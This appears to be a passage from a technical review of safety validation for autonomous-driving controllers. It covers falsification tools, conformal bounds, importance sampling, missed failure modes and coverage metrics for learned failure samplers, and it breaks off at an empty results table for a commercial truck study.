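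A bound of zero is most misleading when Part-X has found no failure, because the reader then has no other reason in the results to doubt it. For AT51, the corresponding requirement for first gear, Part-X found no violation with free inputs and reported zero for both bounds, but ATheNA found violations in five of its ten runs and ForeSee in all ten. However, Part-X used the smooth input curves of its toolbox, Ψ-TaLiRo. These curves may exclude such violations, so zero could be correct for the inputs Part-X searched.

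This explanation cannot apply to CC4 with constrained inputs. Part-X found no violations there and reported zero, but CRLFal and ForeSee found violations with the same input format, so the true share of violating inputs may be tiny but is not zero.

The competition's F-16 model has only three starting angles, the same for every tool. Part-X found no failure there and again printed zero. Four other searches each found a failure in all ten runs, taking 46 to 389 simulations on average. Unless the teams set up the model differently, that zero is also wrong, even though Part-X had handled this kind of model well before.

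### Checking a surrogate on fresh scenarios

A Gaussian process's estimate of its own uncertainty may be wrong. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, instead measure a surrogate's errors on scenarios it was not trained on. Their method simulates scenarios drawn independently from a distribution that the user specifies. It trains the surrogate on half of them, then compares the predicted and actual scores on the other half, called calibration scenarios.

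Suppose there are 99 calibration scenarios and the user accepts a 5% chance that the bound is wrong. The method sorts the 99 errors by size and takes the 95th smallest, say 0.3, as the bound. If a new scenario is drawn from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it is at most 0.3 with a probability of at least 95%.

If the surrogate's lowest prediction anywhere in the parameter space is 0.5, the actual score of a new scenario is at least 0.2 with the same probability, so the probability of failure is at most 5%. This bound holds even if the surrogate is inaccurate. A poor surrogate has large errors, so the range of possible scores usually includes zero, and the method classifies the region's safety as unknown. It can then split the region and repeat the analysis with new simulations.

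With n calibration scenarios and an accepted error probability ε, the method takes the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. There are only n errors, so this rank cannot exceed n, and ε must be at least 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration scenarios, the method cannot certify a failure rate below 1%, however good the surrogate is. A new scenario has a chance of up to one in n + 1 of producing a larger error than any seen so far, and the calibration data do not show how much larger.

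With n calibration scenarios, the method of Fan and colleagues can't certify a failure rate below 1/(n + 1), because the range of scores would have to be infinite. They write that it can potentially provide the needed guarantee with any number of samples, because fewer samples merely widen the range, but this is true only down to that limit. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration scenarios. Fan and colleagues report 95% guarantees for all their case studies, but for the blood-glucose model Simglucose they list only ten simulations per region, half of which would be calibration scenarios. Five calibration scenarios can't certify a failure rate below one in six, so this guarantee appears to go beyond what the method can provide.

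The limit of 1/(n + 1) is about a third of 3/n, but it is a weaker guarantee because it is an average over all the calibration sets that the method might have drawn. The probability of drawing a set whose largest error is exceeded in more than a share t of new scenarios is (1 − t)ⁿ, the same formula as at the start. At t = 1/(n + 1), that probability is about 37%. Reducing it to 5% again requires t to be about 3/n.

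Fan and colleagues label a region safe when the method certifies that at least 95% of its scenarios pass. For one lane-keeping requirement, they report that 100% of the parameter space is safe, which still allows up to 5% of scenarios to fail.

Conformal inference can still use the results of a failed search. The rank argument applies only to the calibration scenarios, so engineers could train the surrogate on the 1,500 guided runs and calibrate it on new, independent ones. The guided runs might make the surrogate more accurate where scores are low, which could help show that a region is safe. But they would not lower the smallest failure rate that can be certified with n calibration scenarios, which is 1/(n + 1). Certifying a rate of one in 10⁹ would still take about a billion calibration scenarios, drawn from a distribution that matches the traffic in which the car will drive.

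## What would measuring the learned model against base distributions add?

Favrin and colleagues proposed measuring the quality of the learned model against base distributions, but they did not say which model or which quality. The model could be either of their agent's two networks, so the proposal has at least three readings:

- Coverage: how much of the failure probability under the base distribution lies in scenarios that the learned falsifier would propose.
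- Prediction: how accurately a learned surrogate predicts the scores of scenarios drawn from the base distribution.
- Realism: how likely the falsifier's scenarios are in ordinary traffic.

Coverage bears most directly on missed failures, and it needs the longest explanation. Prediction and realism are easier to measure but support weaker conclusions.

### Prediction and realism

To measure how well the surrogate predicts, engineers would draw scenarios from the base distribution, simulate them and compare the scores with the surrogate's predictions. They would learn little about failures from the average error, because nearly all ordinary scenarios are safe. Suppose a surrogate is exact everywhere except in one group of failing scenarios, which makes up 2 in 10,000 ordinary scenarios. For that group, it predicts a score of +1 and the simulator returns −1. The average error is only 0.0004,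 and a check on 1,500 random scenarios has a 74% chance of missing the group entirely. Conformal inference can turn such a check into a valid bound on the failure rate, but with n calibration scenarios the bound can't go below 1/(n + 1).

The reward network in the 2021 study would make a poor surrogate for this purpose. It learned from the agent's proposals, which are mostly dangerous, so nothing is known about its accuracy in ordinary traffic. It also estimates the reward exp(−ρ), where ρ is the robustness score, so safe scenarios with different scores have similar rewards. If the true score is 3 and the estimated reward is too high by 0.1, the implied score is 1.9. At a true score of 0, the same error shifts the implied score by only about 0.1.

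Realism helps engineers decide which failures to fix first. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complain that falsification often returns exotic scenarios that don't help engineers set priorities. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, measure realism by drawing scenarios from a learned sampler and averaging the negative logarithm of their probability density under the base distribution. A lower average means the scenarios are more likely.

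A falsifier can score well on this measure without finding any failures. Suppose the eleven numbers that describe a cruise-control scenario were independent and normally distributed. The scenario with every number at its average would then have a density about 245 times that of a typical draw. A falsifier that proposed only this scenario would score as more realistic than actual traffic, but it would find no failures unless the controller failed in that scenario. The measure describes how realistic the discovered failures are and provides no evidence about failures the search missed.

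### From one scenario to a distribution

Coverage compares the *failure distribution*, which is the base distribution restricted to scenarios in which the controller fails, with a distribution supplied by the learned falsifier. The agent in the 2021 study has no distribution to compare, because Favrin and colleagues trained it with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a method whose network returns a single scenario for each input.

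Adding random noise to the eleven numbers would produce a distribution, but only around the scenario the agent already proposes. Training a network with random outputs on the same reward would not help much either. Always proposing the best-scoring scenario earns the highest average reward, so training would push the network towards a single scenario. The reward also does not depend on how common a scenario is, whereas the failure distribution gives common failures more weight.

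The check on starting states causes a further problem, because it moves many proposals exactly onto the boundary of the permitted region. These proposals then have no ordinary probability density, but the calculation below requires one. Discarding proposals that fail the check and drawing again would avoid this.

Another training method, the cross-entropy method, suits the purpose better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* to estimate how often language models get arithmetic word problems wrong. Their program weights each failure in the last batch by its probability under the base distribution divided by its probability under the current sampler, then fits a new sampler to the weighted failures. The weights correct for the current sampler drawing some failures too often and others too rarely, so the sampler moves towards the failure distribution instead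 of the single worst case. If a batch contains no failures, the sampler doesn't change.

Norden and colleagues had already built a learned sampler of driving failures before the 2021 proposal. They started with scenarios from a base distribution and used a method called adaptive multilevel splitting:

1. Simulate the scenarios and discard a fixed share of them, the safest ones.
2. Replace the discarded scenarios with copies of the remaining ones, and change the copies in small random steps that respect the base distribution.
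3. Repeat until the scores fall below the failure threshold, then multiply the shares that got through each round to estimate the failure probability.

If half the scenarios get through each round, it takes about twelve rounds to reach a probability of 3 in 10,000. Norden and colleagues then fitted a normalizing flow to the failures. A normalizing flow is a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution, such as a normal one, into a complicated one whose density it can still calculate.

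### How importance sampling works

With a sampler that has a known density, engineers can estimate the failure probability by *importance sampling*. They draw scenarios from the sampler, where failures are common, and then correct for having drawn them too often. If p(x) is the density of scenario x under the base distribution and q(x) its density under the sampler, the estimate from n runs is

P ≈ (1/n) × [sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that fail]

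A failure that the sampler draws 5,000 times as often as ordinary traffic would produce it therefore counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

The best possible sampler is the failure distribution. Its density is p(x)/P in failing scenarios and zero elsewhere, so every run fails and every weight p(x)/q(x) equals P. A single run would give P exactly. But building this sampler requires already knowing P and every failing scenario, so engineers have to approximate it.

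The correction works only if the sampler can produce every failure that has a positive density under the base distribution, because weighting cannot account for failures that never appear in the sample. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) state this condition in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* and warn that when failures fall into several separate groups, importance sampling can miss less likely failures and make the estimate too low.

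### How many runs a sampler needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove how the number of runs depends on the quality of the sampler. Let f(x) be the density of the failure distribution. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the sampler is

D = average of ln(f(x)/q(x)) over scenarios x drawn from f

D is zero if the sampler matches the failure distribution and grows as the sampler gives failures too little weight. By the theorem, a small relative error requires roughly eᴰ runs. The estimate will probably be too low if the number of runs is well below eᴰ and accurate if it is well above. The margin needed depends on how much ln(f(x)/q(x)) varies from one failure to another.

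Plain Monte Carlo testing samples from the base distribution itself, so f(x)/q(x) is 1/P for every failure, and eᴰ is also 1/P. If the failure probability P is 3 in 10,000, eᴰ is about 3,300, which is the number of runs expected to produce one failure.

A good sampler can do enormously better. The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so plain simulation would need some 10¹⁷ attempts. If one flips a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and reweights the results, eᴰ is only about 5. (The preprint by Chatterjee and Diaconis uses this example but prints a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵ and a sample size of about 10²⁸, which a direct calculation does not reproduce. The theorem does not depend on these numbers.)

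The figure eᴰ can be misleading when a controller has more than one *failure mode*, a group of similar scenarios in which it fails for the same reason. Suppose a controller has two modes, A with probability 1 in 10,000 and B with probability 2 in 10,000. A sampler draws from A 99% of the time and from B 1% of the time, and within each mode it matches the base distribution. Then eᴰ is about 11, but 11 runs have a 90% chance of missing B, which accounts for two thirds of the failure probability.

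Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove an exact condition for avoiding this problem. For a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the relative error vanishes if and only if the number of runs, n, becomes large compared with f(x)/q(x) for nearly all failures x. In the example, this ratio is about 67 for B, so n must be many times 67. With 300 runs, the chance of missing B falls to 5%.

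If the sampler never draws from B, D is infinite and no number of runs is enough. We can't detect this from the share of runs that fail. Beh and colleagues show that a sampler with a small D must produce failures fairly often, but frequent failures don't imply a small D, since a sampler that draws only from A fails in every run and still has an infinite D.

### Can engineers measure the divergence?

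D would be a natural measure of the quality that the 2021 proposal leaves undefined, because D determines the number of runs needed. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) compares several measures of how far a sampler is from its target. The Kullback–Leibler and χ² divergences give stronger lower limits on the number of runs needed than the total variation and Hellinger distances do.

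The choice of measure matters when a sampler omits a small mode. Suppose a sampler faithfully reproduces 99% of the failure distribution but never draws from the mode that makes up the other 1%. The total variation distance is only 0.01, but D is infinite. Swapping the two distributions in the definition of D also gives about 0.01. This sampler is good enough for estimating the total failure probability, which it underestimates by only 1%, but it can't show that no other failure exists.

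Calculating any of these measures requires knowing the failure distribution, including the part that the search missed. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge that their theory may not be very useful in practice, because people use importance sampling when they don't understand the target distribution well.

One substitute is to collect failures by plain Monte Carlo testing and compare the sampler's output with them. The paper by Kruse and colleagues on low-rank mixtures reports a coverage score of this kind, the share of reference scenarios with at least one generated scenario nearby. Collecting 100 reference failures at a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 takes about 333,000 runs, or 28 hours at 0.3 seconds each. A mode that causes 1% of the failures has a 37% chance of not appearing among those 100, in which case a sampler that omits the mode could still get a perfect coverage score.

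### A precise estimate that is three times too low

Suppose a learned falsifier has found failure mode A and reproduces it perfectly, but has never found mode B. The controller fails in every scenario the falsifier draws, and every weight is 0.0001. Whether the falsifier draws ten scenarios or ten million, its estimate of the failure probability is exactly 1 in 10,000, with no spread. The true value is 3 in 10,000. If the falsifier sampled A slightly imperfectly, its estimates would vary a little around the same wrong value.

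Engineers usually judge an importance-sampling estimate by its spread, so this one would look ideal. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated variance is an unreliable test of whether the estimate has converged. For any tolerance, the test will probably pass at some number of runs that is the same for easy and hard problems. They propose testing the largest weight as a share of the sum of all weights instead. That test also passes here, because a thousand equal weights give a share of 0.001. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a similar case in which their test fails.

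The same thing can happen even when the sampler could in principle produce every failure. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a system whose only input is a number from a standard normal distribution and which fails at both extremes. Suppose it fails above 4 and below −4. The total probability of failure is then 6.3 in 100,000, split equally between the two extremes. A sampler with a normal distribution centred on 4 finds the upper failures easily. Its density is positive everywhere, so its estimate is correct on average. But it draws a number below −4 only about once in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ runs, and when it does, that run gets a weight of at least 26 billion. Virtually every experiment will therefore give about half the true probability.

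Arief and colleagues prove that this error does not show up in the spread of the sample. In a test with two inputs and two failure regions, a simple version of the cross-entropy method found only one region. Its probability estimates were consistently about 50% too low, yet the reported relative error was mostly below 5%. A normalizing flow usually has a positive density everywhere too, so it can meet the condition in theory and still miss a mode in practice. Norden and colleagues note that the modes their splitting method finds depend on the number of scenarios and on how well the random steps explore the space. If scenarios near B score as safe, the method may discard every scenario that could have led to B.

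The word problems of Kim and colleagues show how much a missed mode could matter. In one set, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. A sampler that drew only problems with 2/7 would miss the other failures and estimate the failure rate at least 18% too low. Kim and colleagues could check for such errors because each set had only about 100,000 problems and they tested all of them.

### Mixing in ordinary scenarios

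A common safeguard is to draw some scenarios from the base distribution. Kim and colleagues do this, following a 1995 method called defensive sampling. In their tests, the combined method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate. They report results only for models and problem sets where they observed enough failures, so the tests don't show how the method performs when failures are too rare to find.

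If 10% of the draws come from the base distribution, the combined density is at least 0.1 × p(x) for every scenario, so no weight can exceed 10. This removes the enormous weights of the previous example. It does not make an unknown mode much easier to find. Out of 10,000 runs with the sampler of A, about 1,000 now come from the base distribution, and the chance that none of the 10,000 falls in B is

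(1 − 0.1 × 0.0002)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 82%

In that case the estimate is again about 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 0.3%. If one run falls in B, its weight of 10 adds 10 in 10,000 to the estimate, which becomes 11 in 10,000. With two such runs it becomes 21 in 10,000. The average over many experiments is the correct 3 in 10,000, but no single experiment gives an estimate near that.

A larger share of ordinary scenarios improves the odds. The table applies to 10,000 runs.

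| Share from the base distribution | Largest possible weight | Standard error for A | Chance of missing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.3% | 82% |
| 50% | 2 | 1% | 37% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 3% | 17% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 14% |

Since A is already known, 1,000 draws from the learned model are enough to measure it well, and engineers can use the other 9,000 runs to search for unknown modes. If they find B, they can add it to the sampler and estimate both modes precisely. To have a 95% chance of finding B, they need about 15,000 ordinary scenarios, however good the sampler of A is.

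### What an audit can establish

These ordinary scenarios can also be used to bound the probability of failures that the search missed. Favrin and colleagues do not give such a bound, but one can derive it from the 3/n rule for independent tests.

Engineers first write down a rule that decides whether a failing scenario belongs to a known mode. They then draw N new scenarios from the base distribution, simulate them and count the failures that the rule does not assign to a known mode. Let m be the probability that a scenario from the base distribution ends in such a failure. If the count is zero, m is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. This bound does not depend on the quality of the learned model, but it does depend on choosing the rule before the simulations, because engineers could otherwise stretch a known mode to include any new failures they find.

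Showing that m is below one in a million takes 3 million runs. At 0.3 seconds each, one processor needs a little over ten days, and a thousand processors need 15 minutes. If the audit finds one unrecognised failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/N. Engineers could instead add the new mode to their rule and start again with fresh scenarios, but each repeat adds another chance of a false pass, so they would need more than 95% confidence from each audit.

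Plain Monte Carlo testing with no learned model also needs 3 million runs without a failure for a bound of one in a million. The learned model can save only a few of these runs. Engineers could skip the simulation for audit scenarios in a known mode, but if A is the only known mode, it accounts for about 300 of the 3 million. Skipping every scenario that a surrogate predicts to be safe would save many more runs but invalidate the bound, because those are the scenarios in which a missed failure would occur.

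Without further assumptions, no other way of choosing scenarios can do much better than plain Monte Carlo testing. The earlier argument about a million versions of one controller, each with a different hidden flaw, applies here. If the scenarios outside the known modes are divided into groups with a probability of one in a million each, a missed mode could fill any of nearly a million groups. A 95% chance of finding it wherever it lies therefore requires at least about 950,000 runs. Plain Monte Carlo testing needs 3 million, about three times that minimum.

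The learned model therefore makes the estimate for known modes more precise but doesn't change the bound on unknown ones. The added precision may add little to the total. If A has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the audit alone contains about 300 failures from A, enough to estimate its probability to within about 6%. If A has a probability of one in ten million, the audit will probably miss it and the sampler can still measure it precisely, but the bound on unknown failures is ten times A's probability. The sampler is more useful during development. After engineers try to fix A, 10,000 targeted runs can show within an hour whether it still occurs, although the changed controller needs a new audit for all other failures.

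### What assumptions about the failures can buy

The audit needs fewer simulations if engineers can prove that failures occur only in part of the parameter space. Suppose a formal proof shows that a cruise controller is safe whenever the front car brakes at less than 3 m/s², and that only one ordinary scenario in 1,000 has harder braking. Engineers then need to test only those scenarios. If they test 3,000 and all pass, the failure probability among hard-braking scenarios is below 1 in 1,000, so the probability in ordinary traffic is below one in a million. These tests take 15 minutes on one processor, while reaching the same bound by sampling ordinary traffic would take ten days.

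Some researchers claim similar savings for black-box systems. Arief and colleagues say a method has an *efficiency certificate* if the number of runs it needs for a given relative accuracy grows only as a power of ln(1/P). When P falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, this logarithm only doubles, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs 10,000 times as many runs. Their own method has a relaxed certificate, which means its estimate is unlikely to be much below the true probability but may be far above it.

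The promise depends on an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. Each scenario must be described by numbers that increase as the scenario becomes more extreme. The assumption is that if a scenario fails, every scenario at least as extreme in all its numbers also fails. It follows that if a scenario passes, every scenario no more extreme in any number also passes.

A single test can then rule out failures in a large region. Suppose only the strength and duration of the front car's braking vary. One ordinary scenario in a million has braking above 8 m/s², and one in a million has braking that lasts more than ten seconds. If the controller passes a test with braking at 8 m/s² for ten seconds, it must also pass every test with gentler and shorter braking. It can then fail only in scenarios that exceed one of these values, so the probability of failure in an ordinary scenario is at most two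 in a million. Plain Monte Carlo testing would need 1.5 million runs to establish the same bound.

The method of Arief and colleagues applies this reasoning to many tests at once:

1. It collects passing and failing scenarios with any existing search, such as the cross-entropy method.
2. It trains a neural network to separate them. It then adjusts the network's threshold until every scenario labelled safe is no more extreme than some scenario that passed. Under the assumption, the scenarios labelled unsafe now include every failure.
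3. It looks for the most probable scenarios in each part of the unsafe region, and builds a sampler from normal distributions centred on them.
4. It estimates the probability of the unsafe region by importance sampling. This step asks the network, not the simulator, whether a scenario is unsafe, so it can use many draws at little cost.

Arief and colleagues tested the method on the Intelligent Driver Model, the same cruise-control formula used in the 2021 study. The front car changed its acceleration at random every four seconds for a minute, so fifteen numbers describe each scenario. They report that checking whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million took 1,000 simulations and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo testing.

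But the certificate does not strictly cover this test, because Arief and colleagues describe the driving example only as close to orthogonally monotone. Real controllers can violate the monotonicity assumption. Suppose a car has an emergency mode that starts only when the front car brakes harder than 5 m/s². It might crash when the front car brakes at 4.9 m/s² but stop in time at 8 m/s². The method would then use the pass at 8 to wrongly count 4.9 as safe, and the supposed upper bound could be too low. If the front car brakes in several phases, a harder first phase may also make the host car slow down early and leave it better prepared for the next.

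Tests can refute monotonicity by finding a failure milder than some passing scenario, but they cannot establish it. The assumption has the same role as a known limit on how fast scores change, and both need support from the equations or the code. The driving test also had no independent value to check the results against, because plain Monte Carlo testing found no crashes.

The longer version, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), makes two further conditions explicit. Engineers must know the input distribution and be able to change it, and the failure probability must be above zero. If it is zero, no estimate other than zero can have a small relative error. The certificate therefore concerns the size of a failure probability and does not help engineers decide whether any failure exists.

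### Rare under the distribution, but not impossible

With an audit, engineers using the 2021 proposal can report more than that the search found no failure. For example, they could say with 95% confidence that failures outside the known modes occur in fewer than one in a million scenarios under a stated base distribution. Other people can check this claim, and more runs can tighten the bound. The claim may not hold on the road, where traffic may differ from the stated distribution.

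The proposal cannot guarantee that every failure mode will be found, because the bound 3/N is above zero for every N. If a mode occurs once in ten million ordinary scenarios, an audit of 3 million scenarios has a 74% chance of missing it. Measuring the learned model more carefully does not help, because the model contains no information about a mode that no search has found.

Knowing the exact failure probability would not rule out failures either. Controller B, the invented controller with a hidden rule, fails only when the starting gap is 83.217 m. If the base distribution treats the gap as continuous, any exact value has probability zero, so this controller's failure probability is zero even though a counterexample exists.

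## How well do learned falsifiers reproduce the true range of failures?

Some researchers have evaluated learned falsifiers by comparing the failures each one finds with a reference set from random simulations, roughly as the coverage reading of the 2021 proposal suggests. Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford co-authored all of the studies below, so they are not independent of one another.

In most of these studies, a scenario is a sequence of sensor errors. The tested vehicle misjudges another vehicle's position by a different amount at each time step, and the base distribution gives the probability of each error. These studies therefore cover less than the 2021 proposal, which also mentioned weather and the behaviour of other road users.

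### Failure rate, density and coverage

The *failure rate* is the share of a falsifier's proposals that make the controller fail. The other two measures come from *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020), which introduced them for judging computer-generated images. Both start with a ball around each reference failure, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference failures. Then:

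density = (average number of balls that contain a proposal) / k

coverage = share of balls that contain at least one proposal

Density is high when the proposals lie where reference failures are crowded together. Coverage is high when most reference failures have a proposal nearby.

Suppose a controller's failures depend only on the starting gap, and random testing has found nine failures, at 20, 21, 23, 60, 61, 63, 90, 91 and 93 m. With k = 1, the balls around the first three have radii of 1, 1 and 2 m. A falsifier proposes gaps of 20.5 and 21.5 m, and the controller fails at both, so the failure rate is 100%. Each proposal lies in two balls, so the density is 2. But six of the nine balls are empty, so coverage is 33%, and more proposals between 20 and 23 m would not raise it.

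Even a perfect falsifier would not usually score 100% for coverage. Naeem and colleagues prove that if the proposals come from the same distribution as the reference failures, the expected density is 1. For two large samples of equal size, the expected coverage is about 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 97% with k = 5. With ten times as many proposals as reference failures, it rises to about 1 − 1/11ᵏ. For k = 1, the extra proposals raise expected coverage from 50% to 91% without any improvement in the falsifier, so coverage scores are comparable only for the same k and similar sample sizes. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows.

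Coverage can also be high when the falsifier misses a small failure mode. Suppose random testing finds a tenth failure at 40 m, and its nearest neighbour is at 23 m. Its ball then has a radius of 17 m, so a proposal at 23.5 m counts as covering it. With k = 5, this can happen to any mode with five or fewer reference failures.

### Learning all failures, or the likeliest one

Bayesian safety validation, which Moss and colleagues published in 2023, is an early example from the same group. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and chooses three new scenarios per round: one where its predictions are most uncertain, one on the edge of a predicted failure region, and one inside such a region. Moss and colleagues tested it on a neural network that detects runways in camera images, varying only the angle of approach and the distance to the runway.

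They also reported a coverage score, but it measured how evenly the tests filled the parameter space. With two parameters, they could check the surrogate on a grid of 250,000 points. A grid that fine is impossible with a hundred parameters, and the time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests. Later methods dropped the surrogate and trained models to generate failures directly.

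One of these is diffusion-based failure sampling, or DiFS, which Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. A diffusion model is a neural network that starts from random numbers and turns them into a realistic example in many small steps. It learns this by practising on real examples that a program has gradually scrambled. DiFS trains one as follows:

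1. It draws sequences of sensor errors from the base distribution, simulates them and records their robustness scores.
2. It sets a threshold so that a fixed share of the sequences, such as the worst half, score below it.
3. It trains the diffusion model to generate a sequence for any requested score.
4. It requests new sequences with scores between the threshold and outright failure, then simulates them to get their actual scores.
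5. It lowers the threshold to match the worst share of the new batch and retrains the model on every sequence so far that scored below the previous threshold. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the threshold reaches failure.

The published DiFS algorithm uses the base distribution directly only in its first step. The cross-entropy method uses weights to correct for having drawn some failures too often, but DiFS has no such weights. The procedure does not guarantee that the final model generates failures in their true proportions, so those proportions have to be checked.

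*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure instead. A reinforcement learning agent chooses the sensor error at each time step and receives the logarithm of that error's probability as its reward, with a penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence that ends in failure earns the highest total reward. A perfectly trained agent could return that one sequence every time and therefore have almost no coverage.

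The method was first used in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the method found several categories of near mid-air collision in simulations of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and that the results contributed to the system's certification case. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars.

### Scores at an intersection

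Delecki and colleagues compared DiFS with adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method on five problems. In the driving problem, a rule-based controller crosses an intersection while misjudging the position and velocity of a turning car. DiFS could use up to 100,000 simulations, and the reference failures came from 6 million random simulations. They report that DiFS matched the failure distributions better than both other methods and found more varied failures.

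That test always began from the same situation, but Wang, Schlichting and colleagues varied it in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). The tested car enters a four-way intersection from the south, and a second car comes from any of the four directions. The Intelligent Driver Model, the formula from the 2021 study, controls both cars. Each scenario includes 23 observations with four errors each, or 92 numbers. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each direction, for 5 to 30 rounds of 256 scenarios each. If each round simulated only those scenarios, training took at most about 8,000 simulations per model.

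The reference set came from about 771 million random simulations, which ran on a computer cluster for three weeks and produced between 1,017 and 1,892 failures per direction. The same failures were used to score the cross-entropy method.

A follow-up study, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025), compressed each diffusion model into a faster version. The faster version generates a sequence in one step instead of 1,000, and generates 1,000 sequences in 0.28 seconds instead of 25. The table combines the results of both studies.

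| Second car from | Falsifier | Failure rate | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | Diffusion | 21.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| South | Fast version | 26.7% | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| South | Cross-entropy | 0% | none | none |
| North | Diffusion | 0.5% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| North | Fast version | 2.3% | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| North | Cross-entropy | 1.3% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| West | Diffusion | 0.9% | 0.87 | 0.43 |
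| West | Fast version | 1.4% | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| West | Cross-entropy | 0.7% | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| East | Diffusion | 1.6% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| East | Fast version | 1.6% | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| East | Cross-entropy | 1.4% | 0.64 | 0.38 |

The diffusion model had the highest coverage for cars from every direction. For cars from the south, where about one random simulation in 690,000 ends in a collision, more than a fifth of the model's proposals led to failures, while the cross-entropy method found none. The gain over random testing was much smaller for cars from the north, where the model's failure rate was about six times as high.

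For cars from the west, 57% of the reference failures had no generated failure nearby, even though the density was 0.87. This doesn't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that density and coverage were high in all four cases. Judged by density alone, the model would seem nearly as good as the one for cars from the east.

Some of the missing coverage may not matter for safety. For cars from the south, a few of the failures the model missed differed from the others in how the vehicles steered after colliding.

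The fast version for the north shows that the failure rate can be misleading. Compression made the failure rate almost five times higher but cut coverage from 0.90 to 0.20. Someone who compared the two models by how many collisions they produced would have chosen the fast version, even though it omits most of the variety of failures.

Wang and colleagues first tried to train one diffusion model for all four directions. Collisions with cars from the north are about 500 times as common as those with cars from the south, and they soon dominated the training data. The model then missed failure modes that involved the other directions. The researchers could solve this by training a separate model for each direction because they knew there were four, but this wouldn't work for a failure mode that nobody has thought of.

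They then built a new controller that uses the fast models to anticipate collisions. In 130,000 simulations it had 11 collisions, compared with 29 for the Intelligent Driver Model. Both controllers were slow and ran out of time before reaching their destination in about 86% of runs. The falsifiers had learned the failures of the old controller, so their coverage scores do not apply to the new one. Its 11 collisions may belong to failure modes that the old controller never had.

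### When density or coverage misleads

Kruse and colleagues also report coverage, mostly outside road driving, in their two 2025 papers on importance sampling. In one, they use a normalizing flow to transform the simulator's outcomes into a simpler space and search for failures there. They tested this on a small robot, a racing car whose controller drifts round a corner, and the F-16's ground-avoidance system.

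On the robot, which has two failure regions, the ordinary cross-entropy method scored 0.97 for density and 0.38 for coverage. Its estimate of the failure probability was 54% too low on average. With the flow, coverage rose to 0.79, but the estimate was 48% too high. On the racing car, the flow raised coverage from 0.56 to 0.81. Both methods' estimates were close to the reference on average, but those made without the flow varied widely between attempts.

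The F-16 results are an example of a precise but wrong estimate. Over 20 attempts, cross-entropy with the flow underestimated the failure probability by 61.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points and a coverage of 0.59. Missed failures could explain the error, but so could the method's simplified description of the failure region.

The flow also needs a lot of training data before the search begins. For the racing car, training took 500,000 simulations, compared with about 30,000 samples for the reported search. About one in 160 simulations ends in failure, so the training data would have contained about 3,000 failures. Kruse and colleagues used examples from that data to direct the search toward the failures.

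The other paper compares two kinds of sampler: low-rank mixtures, which describe many parameters with a few underlying patterns, and ordinary mixtures of normal distributions. It includes no driving task. In its F-16 test, errors in the roll and pitch sensors can make the aircraft stall or hit the ground. The ordinary mixtures scored 0.65 and 0.89 for coverage, depending on the training method, while the low-rank mixtures scored 0.52 and 0.60. But when Kruse and colleagues plotted the simulated flights, they saw that the ordinary mixtures had produced only stalls, while the low-rank mixtures had produced both kinds of failure.

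The coverage scores were misleading because they compared the sensor errors fed into the simulator rather than the resulting flights. Each scenario had 202 numbers, and two similar sequences of errors can lead to different accidents. The intersection studies avoided this problem by comparing the vehicles' paths.

### A commercial truck

The driving tests described so far all used simple controllers. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The team included engineers from Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks. In the scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while the program adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. At a distance of 50 m, the errors along the road have a standard deviation of 2 m.

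In 2,000 random simulations, which took 26 hours, the truck never collided. The Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40% of its random tests. The learned methods did find collisions:

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs ending in collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
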